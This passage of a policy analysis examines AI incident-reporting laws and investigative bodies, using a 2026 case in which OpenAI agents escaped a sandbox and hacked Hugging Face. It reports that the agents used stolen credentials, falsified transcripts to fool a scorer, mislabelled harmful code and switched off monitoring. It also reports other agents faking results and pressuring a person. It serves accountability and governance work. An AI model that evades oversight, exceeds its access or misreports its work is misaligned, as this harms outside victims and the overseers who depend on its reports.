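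No public account of the July incident mentions an injury, so the weights and loss-of-control categories do not apply. Some experts dispute that OpenAI lost control in any meaningful sense. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argued in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* that people were confusing autonomy with a faulty reward on a task OpenAI had set. This dispute does not change the result under current law, but it would matter a great deal if a legislature removed the injury condition and left "loss of control" undefined.

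The July incident comes closer to the catastrophic-harm category but seems to fall short of its harm threshold. The laws define a catastrophic risk partly by what the model does, and two of the listed behaviours fit July closely: carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and evading the developer's control. But the risk must also be one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm in July as limited. Jacobs (2025), in *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*, overlooked this threshold and told readers that companies would have to notify the state of autonomous cyberattacks, a requirement that would have covered the July incident. The statute mentions such attacks only as part of the definition of catastrophic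 risk.

That leaves the deception category, where Arnold and Llerena thought each element uncertain.

**Deceptive techniques.** In July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything. They could have just been using every available means to complete a task. The evidence of deception is now stronger, because Wijk and colleagues have since found that agents falsified parts of 96 transcripts and that one gave a harmful code change an innocuous description.

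**Deception against the developer to subvert controls or monitoring** is harder to show. The agents meant the falsified entries for the automated scorer rather than for people, and a tool that marks exercises is not obviously "monitoring". The sandbox escape did defeat OpenAI's controls, but it relied on a software flaw. A state lawyer might reply that using someone else's credentials is itself deceptive, because it involves falsely claiming an identity.

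**Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.** Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably meets this element, and that seems right. OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking in a contained setting. It removed some of the models' safeguards for that purpose, but the design did not include an attack on a real company or deception of OpenAI.

Arnold and Llerena consider **materially increased catastrophic risk** the most difficult element, because an incident with no injuries and modest losses falls far short of mass casualties. A reasonable contrary reading is that the words concern what an incident demonstrates, and an incident can demonstrate a danger without causing much harm. OpenAI itself called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident" the day after tracing it, and has since called it a "warning shot", as the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it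 endangered the public* (2026) noted. But the laws provide no baseline for measuring an increase, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk slightly.

Arnold and Llerena were right, based on the facts public in July, that the law arguably did not require a report. The facts published in August considerably strengthen the case that a report was required, but that case still depends on treating either the scorer as monitoring or the stolen credentials as deception.

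No official seems to have argued publicly that OpenAI had to report the incident. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November 2026. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he alleged a public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law. Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), an AFP story, reports that the 31-page filing also accused OpenAI of misleading consumers and the public. Neither account mentions a failure to report under SB 53. The state legislators behind the three laws didn't claim that the laws already covered the incident either. They asked the companies on 4 September to negotiate an industry-wide framework for pacing development, with third parties verifying it, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety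 pact* (2026).

OpenAI may have filed a report anyway. The public has no way to check, because California exempts these reports from its public records law.

Whether EU rules required a report is uncertain for a different reason. The Code treats cyberattacks as serious cybersecurity breaches, which must be reported within five days. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. That could exclude HPIM, OpenAI's research model, so any duty to report might depend on GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a much smaller part in the attack.

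### When reportability depends on the investigation

Arnold and Llerena's main objection to this kind of test is that a developer may need much of the information an incident report is supposed to give officials just to decide whether the law requires a report.

On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence tying its agents to Hugging Face. If California's 15-day reporting period began then, it ended on 4 August, and OpenAI's lawyers would have had to decide by that date whether the agents had used deceptive techniques. Wijk and colleagues learned of the best evidence, the falsified transcripts, only on 15 and 16 August, at least eleven days after that decision. If the lawyers had decided that the agents had not used such techniques, the state would have received no report and would have had no particular reason to ask.

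The wording of the deadlines makes some difference. California's period starts when a developer discovers "the critical safety incident", so a company that has not yet concluded that an event qualifies can argue that the period has not begun. Under the New York and Illinois laws, the period starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. This is an improvement because a company can't postpone the deadline by putting off a decision, but the period still doesn't start until the company has reasonable grounds to believe that the event meets every element of the definition.

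None of these deadlines starts to run until the developer notices an incident. Anthropic's earliest known intrusion took place in January 2026, but the company didn't find it until August, so even a 72-hour rule with a much broader definition of an incident would not have required a report for seven months. A developer that searches its records less thoroughly will have fewer incidents to report, which discourages thorough searches. Arnold and Llerena raise a related concern that companies have a reason to do risk assessments badly or skip them if a duty to report arises only from an assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments.

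Reports from victims could partly make up for this. The state laws allow members of the public to report critical safety incidents, and Hugging Face disclosed its breach on 16 July, four days before OpenAI understood its own part in it. But California's Office of Emergency Services must review only the reports from developers; it "may" review those from the public. A victim will also find it hard to show that an event meets the definition of a critical safety incident. When Hugging Face disclosed its breach, it could not tell whether a frontier model was involved.

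### Changing what triggers a report

Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on whether the information is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. They suggest including events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced capabilities in a dangerous field such as biology or hacking, or that reveal a failure of safety or security. They think deception or loss of control should be sufficient to trigger a report, but not necessary.

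This is the right aim, but an on-call engineer could not easily apply it at two in the morning. Reporting rules would probably work better with triggers that staff can observe without settling what an agent intended. For example, a developer could have to report when an agent:

- enters a computer system outside its test without permission;
- obtains administrator rights that nobody gave it;
- uses credentials belonging to someone else;
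- copies model weights to a place where they should not be.

These triggers would have covered the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents from January to July 2026 listed earlier. They fit the UK AISI case less well, because Claude Mythos 5 had permission to use the internet and the concern was that it used false identities to pressure a real person. Another trigger, for deceiving people outside the test, would cover that case.

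Broader triggers might also have produced an earlier warning. OpenAI's agents first gained administrator access to the internal package server on 26 June, and on-call staff traced suspicious network activity to the test the next day. If the staff had recognised what was happening, a 72-hour rule would have required a notice by 30 June, more than a week before the attack on Hugging Face. A state office probably would not have done anything useful with that notice. But someone at OpenAI would have had to write down what the agents were doing, which might have alerted the leaders who handled the 5 July outage.

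Lower reporting thresholds could send a small office more reports than it can read. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 is the best available guide to how many to expect. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including sandbox escapes, fabricated results and attempts to cover their tracks. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR nonpublic information.

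Few of the 44 are likely to meet the state definition, so the count is a better guide to the pool a broader rule would draw from. Even if developers produced 44 such reports every quarter, an office would receive 176 a year, or three to four a week, which a handful of staff could handle. The true number could be much higher, since it depends on how many agents companies run and how closely they watch them. Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of "80 known incidents", but the news reports do not explain who counted them or what qualified.

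Requiring companies to forward automated alerts would be unworkable. Anthropic's wider search flagged 9.2 million transcripts at its first stage and found no further serious intrusion. Companies should have to report an event once a person has confirmed that it took place, and they should have a deadline for checking serious alerts so that they can't leave them unread.

Rapid reporting can distract the people responding to an incident. On 20 July, while OpenAI's staff were disabling repositories and removing administrator accounts, they should not have had to stop to write a full account for a regulator. Where rapid reporting would interfere with the response, Arnold and Llerena propose a simple notice, followed by a thorough report once the company has resolved the event or officials ask for it. They think the timetable could be more relaxed for many events, including the Hugging Face breach.

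That seems reasonable for the full report but not for the notice. Early repairs can destroy evidence, as the rebuilding of the package server did, and an office can't ask a company to preserve records from an incident it hasn't heard about. A notice with a date, a contact and two sentences of description should take a responder very little time, especially if sending one is not legally an admission of anything.

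The state laws already require something close to a notice, but they don't require a second report. A developer that learns more "may" file an amendment. This is a significant gap. OpenAI changed its description of the second model within a week, and the investigators later contradicted its account of why the agents had attacked. The reporting sections would not have obliged OpenAI to update a filed report on either point. The EU Code's sequence of initial, intermediate and final reports is the closest existing version of what Arnold and Llerena want.

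**Nonpublic models.** The state incident-reporting duties apply whether or not a model is on sale, and California's form includes a question about internal use. Large developers must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Arnold and Llerena criticise a focus on release, which is more evident in the duty to publish transparency reports, since that duty applies only when a developer deploys a model. For incident reports, lowering the threshold would probably help more than rewriting the definition of a covered model. In the EU, the exclusion for research models is the larger problem.

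**Rulemaking.** New York has already adopted part of this remedy. Its office can make rules to implement the RAISE Act and can consider additional reporting requirements, including for information that emerges after a critical safety incident. It can therefore probably demand follow-up reports, but its power to require reports of events outside the statutory definition is less clear. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invites input on the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not on "critical safety incident". The legislature would most likely have to change that definition.

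Developers may fear that their reports will become evidence against them. OpenAI disclosed the July attack voluntarily and in some detail, and four months later California sued it. Its spokesman complained to CBS News that the state had singled out OpenAI for a problem every major lab had identified. The state may well be right to sue, but other companies will have noticed that the lawsuit followed the disclosure. A general duty to report makes candor less of a disadvantage, because competitors have to report too.

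Arnold and Llerena also suggest letting companies anonymise and combine reports. This would suit statistics on minor events, but not incidents that might need investigating, because officials can't secure the records of a company they can't identify. Confidentiality is a better protection in those cases.

### How the receiving offices have handled reports

There is almost no public evidence on how officials handle incident reports or decide which to investigate. Only California has a state office that has been receiving reports under one of these laws. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a secure portal where developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially. No published figures show how many reports have arrived, how quickly officials read them, or whether they asked questions.

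The law's reporting section, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces in full, requires the office to review developers' reports and produce an annual summary with anonymised, aggregated information. It does not require the office to acknowledge a report, follow it up or reach a decision about it. The state's register, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, shows the first summary as due on 1 January 2027, with none filed so far. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's by 2029.

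These summaries will have limited value as a check on the offices. If a state receives only one or two reports in a year, it may struggle to describe them without identifying the developer. A table of how many reports the office received, acknowledged, followed up and closed, with the median time for each step, would show whether the system works without revealing secrets. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, argues more broadly that "reporting is not response", and notes that no federal plan governs what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

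### An intake procedure

An office could set up the following routine with a few staff. It could start now with voluntary cooperation, though some steps will be much more effective once officials can compel answers.

1. **Log the report.** Record when it arrived, who sent it and exactly what they observed, and keep this separate from anyone's explanation. Accept reports from victims who do not know which AI system was involved. Check for earlier reports about the same developer, model or testing partner.
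2. **Confirm receipt the same day.** Give the reporter a case number and a named official. Ask whether the harm is continuing and whether all known victims have been told. If it is continuing, bring in the government's cyber responders at once. New York and Illinois will require large developers to name three contacts in advance, which should save time here.
3. **Order records preserved.** Send this within hours, before grading the case. It should cover transcripts, prompts, copies of any server that staff plan to rebuild, records of when test runs started and stopped, staff messages about the event, and the model itself. If the office has no power to give orders, it should make the request in writing and record the reply.
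4. **Grade the severity.** Use what is already known, and revise the grade as facts arrive. Officials do not need to decide whether an agent "deceived" anyone in order to do this.
5. **Ask follow-up questions.** Set a deadline of a few days for the most urgent ones and allow longer for the rest.
6. **Close, monitor or investigate.** Record who made the decision, the reasons and, for a monitored case, the date on which someone will look at it again.

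Xiyue (2026), in *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, also argues for preserving evidence early. Xiyue presents the blog post as an early-stage proposal, so it is best read as a source of ideas. It suggests that during the first six hours a developer should secure logs, record model and test versions, and document the full sequence of prompts and outputs before settling on an interpretation. The developer's preliminary report would then separate observations from inferences, rank competing explanations, and list missing evidence and disagreements among its investigators.

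That would be a good template for the answers in step 5. Xiyue also wants the developer to reach a preliminary conclusion quickly, which is in tension with the post's warning that commercial pressure pushes companies towards convenient explanations. An intake officer should probably ask for the list of missing evidence before asking for the conclusion.

Arnold and Llerena provide a good starting list of questions, some of which they credit to the researcher Stephen Casper. The questions include how the safeguards differed from those on public models, how much effort it took to regain control, how soon the developer alerted the people affected, whether any harm is continuing, and when the developer plans to restart the test.

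A simple scale is enough for grading:

| Grade | Typical facts | Usual decision |
|---|---|---|
| Low | An agent misbehaved inside its test, reached no outside system, and the cause is understood | Close the case but include it in the statistics |
| Medium | Limited unauthorised access outside the test; the activity has stopped; the developer offers a cause that others can check | Monitor until the answers are satisfactory |
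| High | Access is wide or continuing, an agent defeated its containment, or nobody can explain the cause | Investigate |

A case should move up a grade if evidence is at risk, if similar events happened before, or if the developer can't say how long the activity lasted. One low-grade case, which METR reported and Arnold and Llerena recount, involved a model that was supposed to update a web application but instead produced a screenshot of a fake version. An office should count cases like this, because a rising number would be informative, but it does not need to send anyone to look at the transcripts.

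### Applying the procedure to two incidents

Suppose Hugging Face had reported its breach to such an office on 16 July as an attack by an unidentified AI agent. There are only a few frontier developers, so the office could have sent all of them the attack's technical traces that day and asked each to check its own test runs. OpenAI worked out the connection on 20 July, so the query might have revealed it up to four days earlier. Those days mattered because the agents were still extending their access inside OpenAI's own network.

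The case would qualify as high on the first day because it had a real victim, extensive access and no known cause. Once OpenAI identified itself, the preservation order should have named the storage from the old package server, the scheduling records that might explain why so many agents stopped at once on 12 July, and HPIM, the research model. Follow-up questions would also have mattered, since OpenAI later said that the agents had compromised credentials on four other platforms, as The Decoder reported. Asking about similar earlier events would have led the office to the warning signs of May and June. The office could reasonably have decided to investigate by 21 July, eight days before METR reached its agreement with OpenAI and long before anyone could have settled the deception question.

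Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July calls for a different response. The test runs were over, no model had defeated a sandbox, and investigators could check the stated cause, an open internet connection at Irregular, against configuration records. The most urgent task was making sure all three victims knew. The preservation order should have gone to Irregular as well as Anthropic. A medium grade would have been appropriate, with investigators asking why the models carried on once they were interacting with real systems, how Anthropic had searched its records, and what that search could have missed.

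On 9 September Anthropic disclosed the fourth intrusion, from January. It may have been no more serious than the other three, but it showed that the company's first search had been incomplete and that the problem had begun at least three months earlier than anyone had thought. The office should then have raised the case to high and opened an investigation. It should have first checked Anthropic's second search, without relying on Anthropic's own model to read the transcripts.

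## Choosing who investigates and with what legal powers

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood, but a government office that decides to investigate can also appoint an auditor, send its own staff, or give the case to a standing accident investigation board. These arrangements differ most in who sets the questions and what happens when the company refuses to answer.

### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Speed | Expertise | Power to compel evidence | Typical failure |
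|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor invited by the company | Days to start, weeks to report | High, and current | None | The company sets the scope, and its own conduct goes unexamined |
| Auditor appointed by government | Weeks to start, unless contracts already exist | High, if the government can find specialists without ties to the developer | Borrowed from the agency that appoints it | The mandate is too narrow, or every qualified person has worked for the developer |
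| An agency's own investigators | Weeks to issue a demand, months to obtain and read the answers | Strong on law and evidence, usually weak on AI | Strong, with help from the courts | The agency looks for violations and neglects other causes |
| Standing investigation board | Hours to start if it has staff on call, a year or more for a final report | Strong on method; needs outside help on AI | Depends entirely on its statute | Slow reports, reliance on the companies under investigation, or abolition |

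Outside investigators can work fastest when the company invites them. Wijk and colleagues began work eight days after OpenAI's announcement and published four weeks later, before any US agency had publicly demanded OpenAI's records. But they could not compel OpenAI to provide anything, and OpenAI excluded its staff's conduct from the investigation.

An auditor appointed by government could have the same skills without that limit. The government would write the questions, and the appointing agency could issue a legal demand for anything the company withheld. The agency should have agreements with several organisations before an incident, because if it starts looking for specialists afterwards, it could easily lose a month to contracts and conflict-of-interest checks.

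Agencies that rely on their own staff often lack technical knowledge. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* said that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model in the July incident, but OpenAI had never released it. Before the incident, California's Attorney General planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

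No country appears to have a standing board for AI incidents. The two most useful American precedents had very different powers.

### The National Transportation Safety Board

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents and serious accidents in other forms of transport. Congress created it in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, then made it independent with a 1974 law so that it could criticise the department's regulators. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. No more than three may belong to the same political party. The board determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it cannot fine a company or ground an aircraft. The Secretary of Transportation must reply within 90 days to recommendations addressed to the department.

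By law, the board's investigators can enter the site of an accident, examine wreckage, and inspect relevant records and facilities. They can also subpoena documents and witnesses and ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. In aviation, the board's investigation takes priority over those of other federal agencies, but the FBI takes the lead if the US Attorney General, in consultation with the board's chair, determines that someone may have caused the accident deliberately. A similar law for AI would have to settle who leads when an AI agent deliberately breaks into a company but no person intended it to.

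The board gets most of its technical help through what it calls the party system:

1. An NTSB employee, the investigator-in-charge, takes control of the case.
2. The investigator grants party status to organisations whose staff, products or activities were involved and that can supply technical experts. These usually include the airline, the manufacturer and the unions. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates the industry, takes part by right.
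3. Each party agrees in writing to follow the board's direction. Lawyers, insurers and people representing claimants cannot serve as party representatives.
4. The parties' experts join working groups on subjects such as engines or crew performance. An NTSB specialist leads each group, and its members examine the evidence together and check the factual notes.
5. The parties take no part in the analysis. They may submit their own proposed findings, but NTSB staff write the report and the five members vote on the probable cause in public.

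This arrangement lets a small agency quickly consult people who understand a particular valve or software system. Those people often work for the company that made it. RAND researchers who reviewed the arrangement around 2000 warned that this conflict of interest could compromise the board's work.

The investigation of an Alaska Airlines flight shows that the board's legal powers can secure a company's participation but cannot recover records that the company never made or has already lost. A panel blew off the plane, a Boeing 737 MAX 9, in January 2024. Two months later, the board's chair told the Senate that Boeing had still not named the workers responsible for that part of the plane. Boeing then supplied names, but it had no record of the relevant work and had overwritten the factory's security footage. After a Boeing executive discussed unpublished details of the investigation with reporters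 in June 2024, the board cut off the company's access to investigative information, took away its right to question witnesses at the coming hearing, and said it would subpoena Boeing to appear. The board determined the probable cause in June 2025, about 17 months after the accident.

If the board's rules had applied to the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI, Hugging Face and JFrog would probably all have been parties. OpenAI's engineers would have explained their systems under the direction of a government investigator. OpenAI could have argued that the warning signs from May and June were irrelevant, but it could not have kept them out of the investigation.

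### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The US government has tried to copy the NTSB for computer security. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) in May 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up in early 2022. Its members were senior officials from agencies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency, and executives and researchers from the private sector. They all had other jobs and served part-time. The board could not issue subpoenas. The department asked Congress in 2023 to give the board limited subpoena power, but Congress did not.

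The board's best-known review concerned Microsoft. In 2023, hackers linked to China obtained a digital signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and used it to forge the credentials that open email accounts. A flaw in Microsoft's systems let the key work on business and government accounts as well as personal ones. The hackers read mail belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The State Department noticed the intrusion first because it had written its own alert and paid for more detailed logs than most customers had.

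The board collected information from 20 organisations and experts, including Microsoft, which cooperated. Dmitri Alperovitch, a security expert, served as acting deputy chair for the review in place of Heather Adkins, an executive at Microsoft's competitor Google. In April 2024, after about seven months, the board reported that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. It also found that Microsoft had left a misleading explanation on its website from September 2023 to March 2024. The company had suggested that the hackers probably took the key from a file saved after a software crash, but it had no evidence that the key was ever in that file. It corrected the post only after repeated questions from the board.

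A board without subpoena power can therefore produce a serious investigation when the company cooperates and the government is a major customer, as was the case with Microsoft. But the board could not have stopped Microsoft from answering only the easy questions, and the outcome could have been very different if it had.

The choice of cases was also a weakness. Biden's order told the board to start with the SolarWinds intrusion, in which Russian hackers had reached several federal agencies, but the board reviewed a flaw in widely used software instead. The board included officials from agencies that might have performed badly, which made it a poor judge of those agencies.

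In January 2025, in the first days of the second Trump administration, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB). The board was investigating a large Chinese intrusion into US telephone companies and never finished. Because an executive order had created the board, the administration could dismiss its members without Congress's consent. A government that wants an AI investigation board to outlast a change of administration should establish it by statute.

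### Where the comparison with an air crash holds

In both fields, the manufacturer understands the system far better than any outsider, bystanders can be harmed, and the same fault may exist in products that have not yet failed. Serious events are also rare enough for a small expert body to examine each one closely. These similarities are reasons to borrow the party system and to keep accident investigation separate from industry regulation. Investigations should also be separate from safety agencies, since an agency can be involved in the incident, as UK AISI was when it ran the test in the Claude Mythos 5 case.

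An AI board could not count on the kind of evidence that aviation investigators have. Aviation rules require flight recorders and specify much of what they record, while AI developers decide which logs to keep and for how long. The July agents also falsified parts of their transcripts, which an aircraft cannot do to its recorder. According to California's complaint, as reported in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. An AI board would need records that agents cannot access, and a legislature would have to require developers to keep them before an incident occurs.

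An AI board would also have to spend part of its time looking for incidents, because they can be less obvious than plane crashes. Anthropic's earliest intrusion went unnoticed for about seven months. Crash investigators can compare the wreckage with the aircraft's approved design, but no equivalent document specifies how a model should behave in every situation. AI investigators may therefore struggle to decide whether a particular action was a malfunction.

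Investigations can also take too long to be useful for AI. An airliner type stays in service for decades, so finding a cause after 17 months can still prevent many accidents, but an AI developer may have replaced a model several times by then. An AI board should publish a factual report within weeks, as the NTSB does with its preliminary reports, and should issue urgent recommendations without waiting for the final report.

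AI incidents should be easier to investigate than air crashes in one respect. Investigators can't repeat a crash, but they can run a preserved model a hundred times and change one condition in each run. They lose this advantage if the developer deletes the model or, as OpenAI did with HPIM, restricts access to it. A board's first demand should be that the developer preserve a working copy.

### Dividing the work between public and private investigators

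A government can divide investigative tasks among several bodies. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes to determine how to divide such work. The regimes covered aircraft certification, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial products, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. For each regime, the paper examined who developed the audit method, who collected the evidence and who judged it.

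From these cases they derived a three-step logic.

An audit is critical when the possible harm to outsiders is severe, the risks are uncertain, the company's claims are hard to verify, or the information is sensitive. The more critical the audit, the stronger the case for having a public body, or an auditor it appoints, do the work. An auditor chosen by the company is suitable only where the risks are well understood and the tests are standard.

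The choice of investigator also depends on efficiency, meaning who has the staff, skills and access to do the work, or could build them. Private firms are more useful when there are many audits to do. They certify radio equipment, for instance, while the public regulator mainly oversees the certifiers. In aviation and nuclear cybersecurity, where the stakes are higher and there are fewer companies, public bodies do much more of the work themselves.

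A government then assigns each task to an auditor with the qualities it requires, prioritizing independence for critical tasks and capacity for the rest.

Stein and colleagues did not measure whether the nine regimes worked. They observed how governments had divided the work and assumed that a good fit between task and auditor makes a system effective. Some of their measures are crude. For example, they estimated the uncertainty of a risk partly from the length of the relevant technical standards. They also studied mostly routine audits and did not look at investigations after an accident. Their logic is a sensible way to organise a decision, but it is weak evidence that any particular division of work is best.

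A major AI security incident would be critical on every count. The July incident harmed an uninvolved company, nobody knew at first why the agents had attacked, checking the evidence took substantial resources, and the transcripts contained working attack methods. On this logic, the company under investigation should not choose the investigator. Serious cases are also rare enough that a public body could lead each investigation, although it would need outside specialists for some of the work.

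| Task | Who should lead | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the questions and dates | Government | OpenAI's terms left out its own conduct |
| Securing records | Government, using legal powers | Repairs can destroy evidence, and an invited auditor can't order a company to stop |
| Tracing the intrusion through the victim's systems | Private security firm under a government contract | The methods are well established |
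| Reading transcripts and explaining agents' behaviour | Appointed specialists working with government staff | The skills are rare and mostly outside government |
| Rerunning the model | Government AI institute, or specialists it appoints | The work is sensitive and needs secure facilities |
| Interviewing staff and managers | Government investigators | They may need to compel answers |
| Judging the cause | Board or lead agency | Independence matters most here |

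The developer would still explain its systems and check drafts of the factual findings. For the most sensitive audits, Stein and colleagues suggest a team of officials, publicly appointed experts and senior staff from the developer. This arrangement resembles the party system and would need the same rule that company staff leave before the analysis begins.

### Legal powers in the European Union

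Two articles of the EU AI Act give the European Commission, acting through the EU AI Office, the most specific powers over frontier developers. The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2026.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand a provider's technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the demand and set a deadline.

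Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate the model itself if the documents were not enough or if it is investigating a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can require access through the interface that software developers use or by other technical means, including access to source code. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, with access through the Commission's authority. This is the clearest existing legal basis for a government-appointed auditor of a frontier model.

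A provider that refuses or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can open an informal "structured dialogue" with the provider before using either power.

These powers are better suited to examining a model than to reconstructing an incident. Neither article expressly lets officials interview staff or enter a company's premises. The exclusion of research models makes it uncertain whether the EU reporting duty applies to HPIM, and it could also exempt HPIM from these powers.

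### Legal powers in the United States and the United Kingdom

No federal law gives a US agency the specific job of investigating AI security incidents, but several bodies have broad powers they can use to do so.

**The Federal Trade Commission (FTC)** enforces the law against unfair or deceptive business practices. It can issue a civil investigative demand, a form of subpoena, for documents, written answers and sworn testimony. It can send the demand to anyone likely to hold relevant material, so it could seek records from a testing partner or an auditor. A company can ask the FTC to withdraw or narrow the demand, and the FTC must go to court to enforce it. The FTC normally keeps what it collects confidential unless it brings a case, so the public may learn very little from a thorough inquiry that ends without one.

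**State attorneys general** have similar powers under their own consumer protection laws. They can act without waiting for the federal government, but few have staff who could interpret a million message-board entries.

**Congressional committees** can subpoena documents and witnesses, and question witnesses in public, on any subject relevant to legislation. A letter from one senator cannot compel a response. Committees are good at finding out what executives knew, but much less good at analyzing several hundred transcripts.

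**CAISI and UK AISI** employ people who test frontier models, but neither has a statutory power to demand models, records or interviews from a developer. Both work through voluntary agreements. If OpenAI had refused to show either institute the July transcripts, the institute could have asked again or told ministers. Other authorities could still have used their own powers, and the institute could have lent them its specialists.

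### What governments did in 2026

After the July incident, US officials sent letters, issued subpoenas and filed a lawsuit, but no government body has published an account of what happened.

| Body | Main steps | Position in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House | Received the coalition's letter of 30 July; signed a voluntary accord with six companies on 29 September; created a Super Intelligence Force | No independent investigation announced |
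| FTC | Confirmed an investigation on 30 September; issued demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October | No findings or charges announced |
| Fifteen state attorneys general | Told OpenAI in early August to preserve its records | No joint findings announced |
| California | Served a subpoena around 1 October; sued OpenAI on 16 November | No court ruling |
| US Senate | Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September | No published findings |

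The coalition's letter asked the White House for an investigation with independent auditors, which would have been close to the government-appointed arrangement. MeriTalk reported that the signatories included the Future of Life Institute and Public Citizen. The coalition also wanted the administration to use the findings to build a rules-based process for assessing the risks of advanced AI. The administration does not appear to have taken up the request.

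President Trump signed a "statement of principles" with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies agreed to maintain "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. They also accepted an external auditor, the Associated Press reported in September. The accord is voluntary, so a company would face no legal penalty for refusing to show the auditor its records of an incident.

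The Super Intelligence Force does not look like an investigator either. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* described the force's role as coordinating with the federal government and engaging with consumers and public interest groups. Gizmodo reported that Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Clayton could in principle draw on considerable technical expertise, but nobody has announced that the force will have the power to compel evidence.

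The FTC began its investigation before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, according to NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*, citing Reuters. The agency gave few details when it confirmed the inquiry (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Its October demands were each more than 50 pages long. The subjects included safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, citing Axios. The FTC also plans to question senior executives under oath.

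The FTC could obtain the internal emails and management decisions that METR and Redwood never saw. But it would read them with consumer protection in mind, and may have little interest in causes such as the unsolvable exercises.

The agency's neutrality is also questionable. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already suggested that developers should be liable if agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests then hack someone. He also belongs to a White House AI task force. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* says the task force seems more interested in American leadership of the industry than in regulating it. The first position could bias an investigation against developers and the second in their favor, and a fact-finder should have neither.

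*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) listed METR among the subjects of the investigation. The FTC has not explained why. It may only want the evidence METR holds. If it is investigating METR's own conduct, other auditors may hesitate to accept invitations, and the government would lose some of the best-qualified help.

Fifteen state attorneys general, led by Brenna Bird of Iowa, acted quickly. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reported on 4 August that they had sent OpenAI a letter telling it to keep everything "relating in any way to the July 2026 intrusion of Hugging Face". Such a letter is not a court order, but a company that destroys evidence after receiving one can expect trouble in later litigation. The letter still came two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI could have read it as excluding unrelated incidents from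 the spring.

California went much further, issuing an investigative subpoena and then suing OpenAI less than seven weeks later. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) described the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks at OpenAI. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but had told investigators about more than 80. Bonta's figure of "80 known incidents" therefore comes from OpenAI and does not refer to 80 confirmed attacks.

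If that allegation is right, a state with legal powers learned of about three times as many incidents as the public knew about. It is unclear whether OpenAI gave the number in response to the subpoena or volunteered it. The state also alleges that in a later incident, on 20 September, OpenAI detected within minutes that an agent had escaped its sandbox, but the training run continued for another two hours before people stopped it.

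A lawsuit, however, establishes facts slowly and selectively. Bonta chose the allegations to support claims of public nuisance and unfair competition, and OpenAI's lawyers will now check whatever its engineers say. According to the Associated Press, the state also told the court that the true extent of OpenAI's violations remains unknown, and blamed the company's lack of transparency.

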